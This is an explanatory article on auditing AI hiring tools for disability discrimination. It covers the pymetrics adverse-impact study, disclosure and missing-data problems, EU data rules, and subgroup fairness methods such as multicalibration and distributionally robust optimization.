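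Legal definitions of disability are broad. According to Binns and Kirkham, about 18% of working-age people in the United Kingdom count as disabled in law. British courts and tribunals have accepted spinal muscular atrophy, dyslexia, depression, amnesia, severe eczema and a peanut allergy as disabilities. In the United States, the EEOC explained that a condition whose symptoms come and go still qualifies if it substantially limits a major life activity when active. A person who counts as disabled might therefore struggle with a test in March and have no trouble with it in June.

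For an audit, the most important difference is that disabled people encounter different obstacles in the same tool. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, give the example of an inaccessible testing website. It puts wheelchair users at no disadvantage, but people who rely on assistive technology or navigate only by keyboard may be unable to finish the test. A different tool would divide the same people differently:

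- A timed test that requires a keyboard or trackpad will understate the knowledge of someone with limited manual dexterity, as the EEOC noted.
- A personality test that asks how optimistic applicants are could screen out qualified people with depression, an EEOC example that Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* discusses.
- A lending model that treats correct capitalization as a sign of creditworthiness could mark down people with dyslexia, according to Binns and Kirkham.

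One obstacle can also affect people with very different conditions. According to Trewin and colleagues, software that analyzes applicants' gaze, voice and facial movement on video might exclude autistic people, blind people who don't make eye contact, people with speech disorders or facial paralysis, and stroke survivors. It could misjudge all of them because they look or sound different from the average applicant.

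Jutta Treviranus, an inclusive-design researcher at OCAD University in Toronto, centers her argument on the differences among people who share a label. In *We Count*, a talk about machine learning and disability, she asks her audience to picture everyone's needs as points on a chart. About 80% of the points cluster in the middle fifth of the space, and the other 20% spread across the rest, so people near the edge are far from one another as well as from the average. Treviranus concludes that disabled people have no common identifier in data except their distance from the average, so comparing one bounded group with another will miss many of them. In *The tyranny of the average*, an essay in University Affairs, she adds that systems for certifying AI as ethical dismiss harms to such people as statistically insignificant or anecdotal.

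Her best-known example shows that a narrower label can fail too. In 2015 she tested how models that guide automated vehicles through intersections would respond to a friend who propels herself backwards in her wheelchair. All the models would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers told her to return when the models had been trained on more wheelchair users. When she did, the models made the same error with greater confidence, because they had learned from the added data that people in wheelchairs move forward. This is one person's account of an informal test, and current driving systems may behave differently, but it illustrates how more data about a labeled group can strengthen a wrong conclusion about an unusual member of it.

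None of these writers measured whether hiring outcomes vary more among disabled people than among people of one race or sex. They argue from how the obstacles work, which is convincing for tools that require particular kinds of sight, speech or movement. The argument is weaker when the harm comes from a reaction to disability itself. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that disclosed either a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26% fewer positive responses from employers. The two conditions have little in common, but a combined comparison still detected the harm. The 26% gap corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.74, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

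### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence that averages hide disparities in a working hiring system concerns race, not disability. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which makes game-based assessments. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto its findings.

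Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read them all.

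The company tried to remove bias from each model, and its researchers had earlier found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all the applications. They then tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Some of the hundreds of positions would fail this test by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings.

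| Group | Selection rate, all positions combined | Impact ratio, all positions combined | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction | Share of the group's applications going to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
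| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The combined ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, the same as for disabled applicants in the running example. Averaging the ratios from each position gives 0.84, which still passes. Yet 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants even after the correction. These popular positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of the total, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

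If the models at those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications to those positions, about 29 in every 100, would have succeeded. That would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants by 7.4 percentage points, more than the 5.8-point gap between Black and white applicants. The two figures use slightly different comparisons, but they suggest that a minority of positions produced most or all of the overall gap, which the other positions diluted.

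Grouping positions by occupation did not solve the problem. The average ratios that Bommasani and colleagues calculated this way stayed above 0.8 for every group except Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering. In business and financial jobs, Black applicants had an average ratio of 0.83, even though 14% of the positions had adverse impact after correction. New York City's audit rule has the same weakness. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example seems to merge data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor could therefore publish a combined ratio of 0.90 without disclosing any of the 82 positions.

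The study shows a disparity in recommendations that justifies an investigation but does not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, did not know how employers used the recommendations, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. They think they probably undercounted the affected positions, partly because most applicants did not report their race. Other vendors' tools, especially those that read résumés, may behave differently.

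### What the pymetrics records can reveal about smaller groups

The records contain no information about disability. The researchers also removed applications without a score, so people who could not finish the games may be missing from the data. The study therefore does not estimate how disabled applicants fared. It does show that a vendor can try to remove bias from its models, pass a combined audit and still have large disparities in results that nobody checked.

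Its method would be hard to apply to a small group. If blind people made up 0.2% of applicants, as in the running example, the average position would have about five blind applicants. In this data, 40% of applicants reported their race. If the same share of blind applicants disclosed their blindness, an auditor could identify two of the five, too few to establish a disparity even if the model rejected both.

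Another part of the study is more relevant to people who belong to no recorded group. Among applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, the figure would be about 3%. One likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so unusual play could count against the same person at several employers. Bommasani and colleagues ran a similar analysis on an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of repeated rejection in that experiment was close to chance.

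People rejected everywhere may not share a race, sex or disability, so comparing groups might not reveal them. Some may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose. To examine this, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. Each received at least 52 recommendations. This is good evidence that total exclusion was rare among people who completed the games, but weak evidence about blind applicants. If they made up 0.2% of applicants, a sample of 939 would include only about two on average, and none 15% of the time.

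### Dividing the data further

If averages hide harm, an auditor can divide the data into smaller groups, which worked for pymetrics' positions. This can make a harm easier to detect despite the smaller samples. Suppose a harm affects only a subgroup that makes up a fraction x of a category, and the comparison group is large. Testing the subgroup alone makes the gap 1/x times as large but the typical chance gap only 1/√x times as large, so the z-statistic is 1/√x times as large. For the blind applicants, x is 0.1, so z rises from 1.40 for all disabled applicants to about 4.5 for blind applicants alone.

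Dividing people by a trait unrelated to the harm makes the harm harder to detect. Suppose the auditor splits the 200 disabled applicants into ten regional groups of 20, each with two blind members. Each group still has an impact ratio of 0.90, but its z-statistic falls to about 0.4 because it contains only a tenth of the disabled applicants.

Medical labels can be just as unhelpful. Suppose video software rejects 20 disabled applicants because of their facial expressions, four from each of five diagnostic groups of 40 people. Every group has a ratio of 0.90 and a z-statistic of about 0.6. But an approximate grouping can work. If the auditor of the memory game could identify 60 applicants with vision impairments, including the 20 who can't see the screen, the group's ratio would be 0.67 and its z-statistic 2.6.

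Bommasani and colleagues also divided applicants by both race and sex. They could test 660 positions for Black women and 734 for Black men, down from 772 for all Black applicants. The positions with adverse impact received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% for all Black applicants. Part of this increase may be an artifact, because the impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, and the highest rate is more likely to be high by luck when there are more groups and each is smaller.

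These groups were still large. Black women alone submitted about 68,000 applications. Trewin considers it impractical to test every possible disability subgroup, because there will rarely be enough people or detail about their disabilities. An auditor has to choose a few divisions, and the right ones depend on where the obstacle is. It made sense to separate the positions in the pymetrics data because racial disparities varied between them and the company trained models separately for its clients. But 12 of the games were the same everywhere, so an applicant who could not play one of them would face the same obstacle at every employer. To find that harm, an auditor should combine the positions and separate applicants by whether they can play the game. If 0.2% of applicants were blind, they would account for about 8,400 applications across the whole data set, compared with five at each position.

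Trewin and colleagues prefer individual fairness, an approach that avoids group labels. It requires a system to give similar outcomes to people who are similar in the ways that matter for the decision. An auditor could check this without knowing who is disabled, but would first need a fair measure of similarity. Trewin warns that disability can affect the measure itself, such as the time people take to finish a test. The memory game has the same problem. If the auditor compares applicants by their game scores, a blind person with an excellent memory looks the same as a sighted person with a poor one. The tool rejects both, so it passes the audit. To catch the error, the auditor would need another way to measure the blind applicant's memory.

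## People the data do not record

To compare blind applicants with everyone else, an auditor needs to know who is blind and what the tool decided about each person. The calculations so far have mostly relied on having both. But many disabled applicants don't tell employers about their disability, and some leave the process before the tool scores them.

### Why employers seldom know who is disabled

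The ADA generally forbids American employers to ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. This rule keeps employers from using the answers to reject people, but it also leaves most employers without disability data for an audit.

The ADA National Network's *When can an employer ask an applicant to “self-identify” as having a disability?* describes exceptions. An employer may ask when another federal law requires it. Federal contractors could also invite applicants to identify themselves under Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires affirmative action for disabled people. They had to keep the answers confidential and separate from ordinary personnel records.

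Until recently, contractors had to make this invitation on a standard government form. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self‐Identification of Disability Form* page, a rule published on August 21, 2026 discontinued the form from September 21. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports the department's argument that the requirement made contractors ask questions that the ADA "explicitly forbids". The rule also ended contractors' duty to collect and report disability data.

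Contractors may still ask for this information where doing so is lawful on other grounds, and people may volunteer it when they request an accommodation, as Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026) explains. So contractors will probably get it mainly from people who need a change to the process.

### How many people disclose

The disclosure rate is the share of people with a characteristic who report it to the body that holds the data. Estimating it requires a second source, ideally a survey in which people risk less by answering.

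The Australian federal government's personnel records listed 5.8% of employees as disabled in June 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Appendix 2 – State of the Service additional data*. In that year's staff census, which NDIA's *Australian Public Service (APS) Employee Census* describes as anonymous, 12.5% of respondents reported an ongoing disability. Of these, 45.2% said they had entered it in their agency's personnel system, 33.6% said they had not, and 21.2% weren't sure. Those who said they had entered it make up 5.7% of all respondents, which is close to the share in the personnel records.

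The census also asked people why they had not shared the information, and let them choose several reasons. The most common was that they saw no reason or benefit (45.9%), followed by not needing any adjustments (41.5%) and fear of discrimination (38.7%). A third considered it private, and 27% said nobody had ever asked. The fear of discrimination is reasonable, given how employers responded to cover letters that disclosed a disability.

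NHS England's *NHS Workforce Disability Equality Standard* reports a larger gap. In March 2024, 5.7% of staff at National Health Service trusts had declared a disability on their staff record, and the status of another 14.3% was unknown. In the staff survey, 25% reported a physical or mental condition lasting a year or more. These figures suggest that about 23% of disabled staff had declared their disability on the staff record. The comparison is rough, because the survey question is broader than the one on the staff record and only 48% of staff responded.

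Even if everyone with an unknown status were disabled, the disabled share in the NHS records would be only 20%. Some staff with long-term conditions therefore probably answered "no", perhaps because they don't think of their condition as a disability. An auditor who excluded the blank records would still count these people as not disabled.

*Engaging Employees to Measure Success* describes a 2019 survey by NILG, an American contractors' group, in which most companies reported that only 1–2% of their workforce identified as disabled.

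Only a third had seen that share rise since the government revised its rules in 2014, *Engaging Employees to Measure Success* (2021) adds.

All these figures describe employees. Applicants have more to lose by disclosing, so they may do so less often, although an applicant who can't take a test without an accommodation has a strong reason to disclose.

Missing answers also make it hard to say how many people are disabled. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Employment of people with disability* gives each agency's disabled staff as a share of all staff and as a share of staff whose disability status is on record. These shares are 5.8% and 7.8% for the whole service, and 10.6% and 27.8% for the National Disability Insurance Agency, which implies that only about 38% of that agency's staff have a recorded status. The commission considers the second figure useful because missing data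 does not influence it, but that is true only if people who leave the question blank are as likely to be disabled as people who answer it.

### How missing labels change the ratio

Suppose disabled applicants disclose at random, so that those who do are typical of the rest. The recorded group then has the right selection rate on average, but the others end up in the comparison group and pull its rate toward their own. If R is the true impact ratio and m is the share of the comparison group who are undisclosed disabled people, then:

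recorded ratio = R ÷ [1 − m(1 − R)]

When few applicants are disabled, nondisclosure hardly changes the measured ratio of disabled to non-disabled applicants' selection rates. But if a quarter of applicants are disabled and a quarter of those disclose, disabled people make up 20% of the applicants recorded as non-disabled. A true ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, then appears as 0.82, which passes.

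In the running example, the smaller sample matters more. If 20% of the disabled applicants disclose, the auditor can identify 40 of the 200, including four of the 20 blind applicants. The ratio stays at 0.90, but the z-statistic falls from 1.40 to 0.62. Testing blind applicants separately also stops working, because all four would be rejected by chance about 6% of the time. For a small group, an audit with a 20% disclosure rate needs about five times as many applicants to reach the same power as one with full disclosure.

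Disclosure is unlikely to be random, however. The next table keeps the outcomes of the running example the same and changes only who discloses.

| Who discloses | Recorded disabled applicants | Number who advance | Impact ratio | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 20% of blind and 20% of other disabled applicants | 40 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 90% of blind and 20% of other disabled applicants | 54 | 18 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
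| No blind and 20% of other disabled applicants | 36 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

If people disclose mainly because they need an accommodation, the recorded group overrepresents those who face an obstacle and the ratio is too low, but the ratio is too high if people who expect to fare badly stay silent. The Australian answers suggest that both happen, since many employees kept quiet because they needed no adjustments and many because they feared discrimination.

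The bias has a simple form when disclosure depends on the outcome. The odds of advancing are the number of people who advance divided by the number rejected, and:

recorded odds = true odds × (disclosure rate of those who advanced ÷ disclosure rate of those rejected)

An employer might, for example, fill gaps in its application records from its personnel files, which cover only the people it hired. Suppose 90 of 200 disabled applicants advance, a rate of 45%, compared with 50% for other applicants. If disability is recorded for 40% of the disabled applicants who advanced but only 20% of those rejected, the records show 36 successes among 58 disabled applicants, or 62%, and disabled applicants appear to do better than everyone else.

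Reassuring results are hard to interpret when some people don't declare a disability. NHS England found that trusts appointed 19.8% of shortlisted disabled candidates and 19.5% of the others. If the disabled candidates who got the job were one and a half times as likely to have declared their disability as those who didn't, the true rate for disabled candidates would be about 14%. The opposite pattern would mean that disabled candidates did better than the figures suggest, and the appointment rates alone can't show which pattern is real.

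### Applicants who leave before the tool scores them

A blind applicant may close the game because it doesn't work with a screen reader, or may ask for another process and take an interview instead. An audit that covers only people the tool scored will miss this applicant either way. New York City's definition of a candidate has this effect, and Bommasani and colleagues removed unscored applicants from the pymetrics records.

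If all 20 blind applicants quit at the game, the audit covers 180 disabled applicants, of whom 90 (50%) advance. That matches the rate for everyone else, so the impact ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.00. A larger sample would give the same result. A vendor would therefore get a better audit result if its game crashed when blind applicants opened it than if it gave them a score of zero.

Counting people from the start of the process corrects this. The share of starters who advance is the share who finish multiplied by the share of finishers who advance. If the completion ratio is one group's completion rate divided by the other's, then:

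ratio from the start = completion ratio × impact ratio among those scored

In the example, 90% of disabled applicants and 100% of other applicants finish, so the completion ratio is 0.90. Multiplying it by 1.00 gives the original 0.90.

Completion rates can reveal more than selection rates. Suppose all 20 blind applicants quit, and a tenth of everyone else quits for ordinary reasons such as another job offer. Then 38 of the 200 disabled applicants quit (19%), compared with 980 of the 9,800 applicants without a disability (10%). The z-statistic for this gap is 4.2, compared with 1.40 for selection rates. It is higher because blind applicants differ more from others in how often they quit (100% against 10%) than in how often they advance (0% against 50%), and because a rate near 10% varies less by chance than one near 50%.

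This works only if the employer learns about disabilities before the game. If the question comes at the end, the employer has no disability data on people who quit, and the auditor sees only that 1,018 people left. The auditor also can't tell from a gap in completion why people quit.

The audit has to include the outcomes of applicants who move to another process. If ten of the 20 blind applicants advance after an interview, the accommodation worked, and the ratio of 1.00 describes the outcome fairly. But an audit of the game alone would still give 1.00 if none of them advanced.

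### Europe's rules on sensitive data

While the United States has cut back on collecting disability data, the European Union has made it easier to use such data to test AI systems. European law treats health and ethnicity as "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created one such ground by letting providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include recruitment software.

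The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers (organizations that use AI systems) and systems that are not high-risk. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the new article has been in force since July 27, 2026. An employer that buys a hiring tool can now rely on Article 4a directly instead of leaving the work to the vendor.

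In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing the extra processing only in narrowly defined situations where the risk from bias is demonstrably serious, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final text requires strict necessity but is broader, covering any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

Article 4a mainly permits testing for bias, and it creates no new duty to test for deployers or for providers of systems that are not high-risk. Another article does require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but for hiring tools that duty applies only from December 2, 2027. Article 4a does not require applicants to disclose a disability, so it does little about low disclosure rates.

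Some of its safeguards also make it harder to check for bias against small groups. Users must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They cannot share the sensitive data with other parties, which makes it hard for ten employers with two blind applicants each to combine their records. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which limits how long an employer can accumulate cases. The employer could keep totals, but a total for two people may still identify them.

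Binns and Kirkham noted that in British law, data protection rules may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision, even where equality law in practice requires it.

### Confidential collection and statistical proxies

An independent body could instead collect disability information from applicants and hiring outcomes from employers, and publish only totals. People might disclose more to a body that has no say in whether they get the job, and it could pool applicants from many employers. The data could not be fully anonymous, because the body would have to link each person's disability to their outcome. An anonymous survey such as the Australian census can show that personnel records miss many disabled employees, but it can't show whether a hiring tool rejected disabled applicants.

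In the EU, Article 4a bans access by other parties, which seems to prevent an employer from sending its disability records to such a body. The body might instead collect the information directly from applicants with their explicit consent, which is a separate legal ground.

Analysts who lack data on race can estimate it. One common method uses the racial makeup of people who share an applicant's surname, and of the applicant's neighborhood, to calculate the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. This is useful when many people don't report their race, as in the pymetrics records. But surnames can't be used to estimate disability, and neighborhoods are little help.

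Health records or signs of assistive technology might identify some disabled people, but even an accurate proxy works badly for a rare group. Suppose software that detects screen readers flagged 16 of the 20 blind applicants and only 1% of everyone else. The flagged group would contain 116 people, 100 of whom are not blind. About 50 of the 116 would advance, giving an impact ratio of 0.86 and a z-statistic of 1.5, so the proxy would obscure the harm to blind applicants much as the broad label "disabled" does.

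Such a proxy would also reveal what some applicants chose not to disclose. White warns in *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities* that data that makes systems fairer to disabled people can also expose their disabilities, directly or indirectly, and so make discrimination easier. White adds that some people, perhaps because of their disability, cannot give informed consent to data collection or would find the choice very hard to understand.

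### Whether more disability data is worth collecting

The best argument for collecting this data is that incomplete records can still expose large disparities. NHS England found that disabled staff were about twice as likely as others to enter formal proceedings over their performance (0.29% against 0.14%). Some of this gap may exist because people declare a disability once their job is at risk, but the gap still gives the health service good reason to investigate. Disclosure can also improve. The share of NHS staff declaring a disability rose from 3.1% in 2018 to 5.7% in 2024, while the share whose status was unknown fell from 25.4% to 14.3%.

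Disability organizations in the United States have defended collecting disability data. Disability:IN, which works with businesses on disability inclusion, supported keeping the self-identification requirement for contractors. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD, 2026) condemned its removal and accused the government of taking away tools for equal opportunity.

In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), published a week before the EU's new regulation, disability and human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening doubts that representative disability data is achievable. Under human rights law, disability arises when a long-term impairment meets barriers in a person's surroundings, so a medical label captures only part of it. Subgroups of disabled people are also small and varied, and some may never be large enough to represent. She argues that if the data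 can't correct the bias, it is harder to claim that collecting it is necessary.

This objection is stronger against collecting data to train models than against collecting it for audits. A model may need many examples of unusual speech to recognize it, but an auditor can learn a lot from an unrepresentative sample when the harm is severe. If five blind volunteers all fail to open the memory game, that is good evidence of an obstacle, even though they can't represent blind people in general.

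Duell-Piening also argues that disabled people are easier to identify in supposedly anonymous data, because a few linked characteristics may single them out. Suppose the data set in the running example lists each applicant's sex, one of five age bands and one of ten regions, which gives 100 combinations. If applicants are spread evenly, each combination contains 98 people without a disability, but about 83% of the 20 blind applicants would be the only blind person with their combination. Anyone who knew such an applicant's sex, age and region could find their record without needing a name.

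Technical protections help less when groups are small. Differential privacy, which White recommends, adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included. Noise of about three people hardly affects a count of 500. But if ten of 20 blind applicants are expected to advance, chance alone typically moves the count by only about two, so the noise would be larger than the variation the auditor already has to allow for.

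Her final objection is that a drive for complete data could pressure people to disclose information they have legitimate reasons to withhold, especially if they need a service and have no alternative. She wants disabled people to help decide how organizations categorize and use this data, and to keep the right not to disclose. Voluntary collection preserves that right but brings back the selective disclosure that biases the ratio. An employer can reduce the problem by explaining what the data is for, since the most common reason Australian employees gave for not sharing was that they saw no point in it.

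## Audits that search many subgroups

Even an auditor with complete disability records has to decide which groups to compare, and a poor choice can hide the harm. Computer scientists have developed methods to make this choice less important. Some check thousands of overlapping subgroups at once, and others protect groups that nobody has listed. All of them improve on comparing a few broad categories, but each has a minimum group size, either set explicitly or implied by the mathematics.

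### Finding the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a tool that advances only Black men and white women. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply in equal numbers, half of each sex and half of each race advance. Comparing applicants by sex alone or by race alone therefore shows parity, although no Black woman advances.

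Their remedy is to require near-parity for every subgroup in a large family, such as all combinations of race, sex, age and disability. Each subgroup gets a score:

score = subgroup's share of all applicants × gap between its selection rate and the overall rate

A tool is fair at tolerance γ if no subgroup in the family scores above γ.

A family of subgroups can be too large to check one by one, so Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor trains a model to predict the tool's decisions from people's protected characteristics alone. If those characteristics help predict the decisions, the tool treats some subgroups differently, and the people the model predicts will be rejected form a subgroup worth examining. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can find the worst subgroup in every data set, but ordinary learning methods often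 work. The researchers used linear regression to search subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a data set on communities and crime.

Searches across many subgroups find real problems. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 showed that common methods for making models fairer often achieve parity between groups defined by one attribute but leave substantial disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

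A subgroup's score can be the same whether a few people are harmed severely or many are harmed slightly. In the running example, blind applicants are 0.2% of the pool and advance at a rate about 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.002 × 0.5, or 0.001. A gap of only 0.2 points for half of all applicants gives the same score, 0.5 × 0.002. The score equals the number of advances a subgroup loses divided by the total number of applicants, and each of these subgroups loses ten. Ten of the 20 blind applicants would have advanced under equal treatment, but the group has lost all chance of the job. In the other subgroup, the ten lost advances are spread across 5,000 people, whose chances barely change.

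| Group | Share of applicants | Gap from overall rate | Score | Typical score from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind applicants | 0.2% | 49.9 points | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| All disabled applicants | 2% | 4.9 points | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Half of all applicants, with a 0.2-point gap | 50% | 0.2 points | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |

Himmelreich and colleagues point out that if the auditor sets γ at 0.01, no disparity affecting a group smaller than 1% of the pool can violate the standard. The auditor would have to set γ slightly below 0.001 to catch the exclusion of blind applicants. But at that tolerance, a tool that treats men and women identically would fail the audit on sex alone about 69% of the time, because chance gaps between two groups of 5,000 usually score above γ.

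The search also covers only subgroups that the recorded protected attributes can define. If the records show disability only as yes or no, the search can include disabled women over 50 but not blind applicants.

### The case for weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting as statistically necessary. Suppose an auditor dropped it and flagged every subgroup whose rate was 50 percentage points below average. If a fair tool advanced half of 10,000 applicants, and the auditor split them into 2,000 groups of five, about 62 groups would have no successful members by chance. Each would show the same gap as the blind applicants.

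An auditor who may choose any group after seeing the results can always find a disparity because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore limit the search to families of fairly simple groups and require enough data to estimate every group's score at once. The number of people needed grows with the complexity of the family and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept in each score. For an error of 0.001, 1/ε² is a million. This sample size requirement is for the worst case, and an auditor who names a single group in advance needs far fewer people.

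Audits need to allow for group size, but weighting each gap by the group's share overcorrects. If one group is a hundredth the size of another, its gaps will be about ten times as large by chance, but they count only a hundredth as much. Weighting by the square root of the share would make the scores that small and large groups get by chance roughly equal. It would also be close to an ordinary z-test, which gives about 4.5 for the blind applicants.

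A group one tenth the size of another may also suffer a disparity ten times as large and still pass, which is why Himmelreich and colleagues consider the weighting unjust. A developer can even get a better score by leaving members of a group out of the data. In their example, a model is right about 15% of a group's members and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.007, but if it makes up 20%, its score is 0.14. Ferrara and colleagues add that the auditor still has to choose the tolerance with no guidance from the data.

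### Accurate predictions for every identifiable group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, use accurate predictions as the standard instead of equal selection rates. A model is calibrated if, among applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of doing a job well, about 70% would do it well. A model can be calibrated for a group and still harm some of its members. For example, if it gives everyone in the group the group's average chance, the best-qualified members are rated no higher than the rest.

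Multicalibration guards against this by requiring predictions to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The method starts with any predictions and looks for people within one of the groups who have about the same prediction but whose average outcome differs from it by more than a tolerance α. It shifts their predictions toward the true average and repeats the search until no such cases remain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this takes a limited number of steps. A developer can apply the method to an existing model with almost no loss of accuracy.

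The developer has to supply people's data, their actual outcomes, the family of sets, the tolerance α and a minimum share γ. (This γ is a group size, unlike the tolerance in the previous method.) The guarantee covers only sets that contain at least a share γ of the population. Leaving out constants, the number of examples needed is at most about:

log(number of sets) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

The number of examples an audit needs depends far more on group size, γ, than on the number of sets it checks. Lowering γ from 20% to 0.2% raises the requirement a thousandfold, while checking a million sets instead of a thousand only doubles it.

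Multicalibration has an advantage for people whose disability nobody recorded. Its sets do not have to depend on protected attributes, as long as a simple calculation on the available data can determine who belongs to them. If the memory game logs every click, one set could be "applicants who never selected a card", which might include most of the blind applicants even if none of them disclosed their blindness.

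The method also needs a sound measure of the outcome, which is harder to get here. If the outcome is the game score, a prediction that blind applicants will fail is perfectly calibrated. The employer has no results for blind applicants if the outcome is job performance, because it never hired any. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain too few examples from a group, or too little detail to identify its qualified members. They also say that multicalibration does not address unfair data.

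### Training for the worst case without group labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) do not use a list of groups in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model may serve it badly. If members of that group then stop using the product, the next version learns from even fewer of them.

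Their alternative is distributionally robust optimization. Instead of minimizing the average loss on the data as it stands, the developer considers every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original and minimizes the loss under the worst one. In practice, training ignores examples with a loss below a cutoff and gives extra weight to those with the largest losses. The developer supplies the data, the loss measure and an assumed share a for the smallest group. The permitted distance is:

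r = (1/a − 1)²

The worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the average loss of every group whose share is at least *a*, whether or not anyone has identified the group.

For a group that makes up 20% of the data, r is 16. For blind applicants, at 0.2%, it is about 249,000, large enough to put all the weight on a handful of people. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. With this r, a single error among 10,000 applicants would raise the worst-case loss to 1, and the guarantee would be only that no group's error rate exceeds 100%. Even when a is 20%, an overall error rate of 6% would also raise the worst-case loss to 1. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose for small groups and for losses of this kind.

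In their experiments, which used smoother losses, the method did better than its guarantee. In one simulation, they tuned it for a smallest group of 20%, and accuracy stayed at about 75% even for a group that made up only 1%. They also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English. Median user satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%.

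This approach needs no group labels, but it works only when a harm appears in the data as a large loss. If the game causes the training data to list a blind applicant as having a poor memory, a model that predicts a poor memory for that applicant has a low loss. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those whom society has historically mistreated. The method also doesn't identify the affected groups for an auditor to investigate.

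### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who ran a separate test at the 5% level on each of 2,592 intersectional groups would expect about 130 significant results even from a perfectly fair tool. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers two ways to deal with this problem. Both need a collection of groups, a measure of performance, and a record of the tool's decisions on people who were not in its training data. The groups can depend on characteristics that the tool never uses, as long as those characteristics are recorded.

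One procedure calculates a margin of error for each group so that, with 95% probability, all the margins hold at once. The auditor resamples the data many times, records the largest estimation error across all groups in each resample, and uses the 95th percentile of these errors to set the margins. Tiny groups would usually produce the largest errors, so the auditor chooses a threshold for a group's share of the data, which is 1% in the paper's examples. As a group's share shrinks toward the threshold, its margin widens with the inverse square root of the share, as in ordinary statistics. Below the threshold, it widens much faster, with the inverse square.

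Suppose the family contains all 200 disabled applicants and the 20 blind applicants. With a threshold of 1%, the formula gives a margin of about 6 points for disabled applicants and more than 200 points for blind applicants, although no gap can exceed 100 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% would reduce the blind applicants' margin to about 20 points, small enough to reveal their exclusion. But the guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 observations, margins that should have held 90% of the time held only 82–84% of the time.

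More data makes the margin much narrower. With 4.2 million applications, as in the pymetrics records, the margin for a group making up 0.2% of the data would be about 10 points, even at the 1% threshold. A vendor with that much data could use this procedure to check blind applicants alongside other groups if it knew which applicants were blind.

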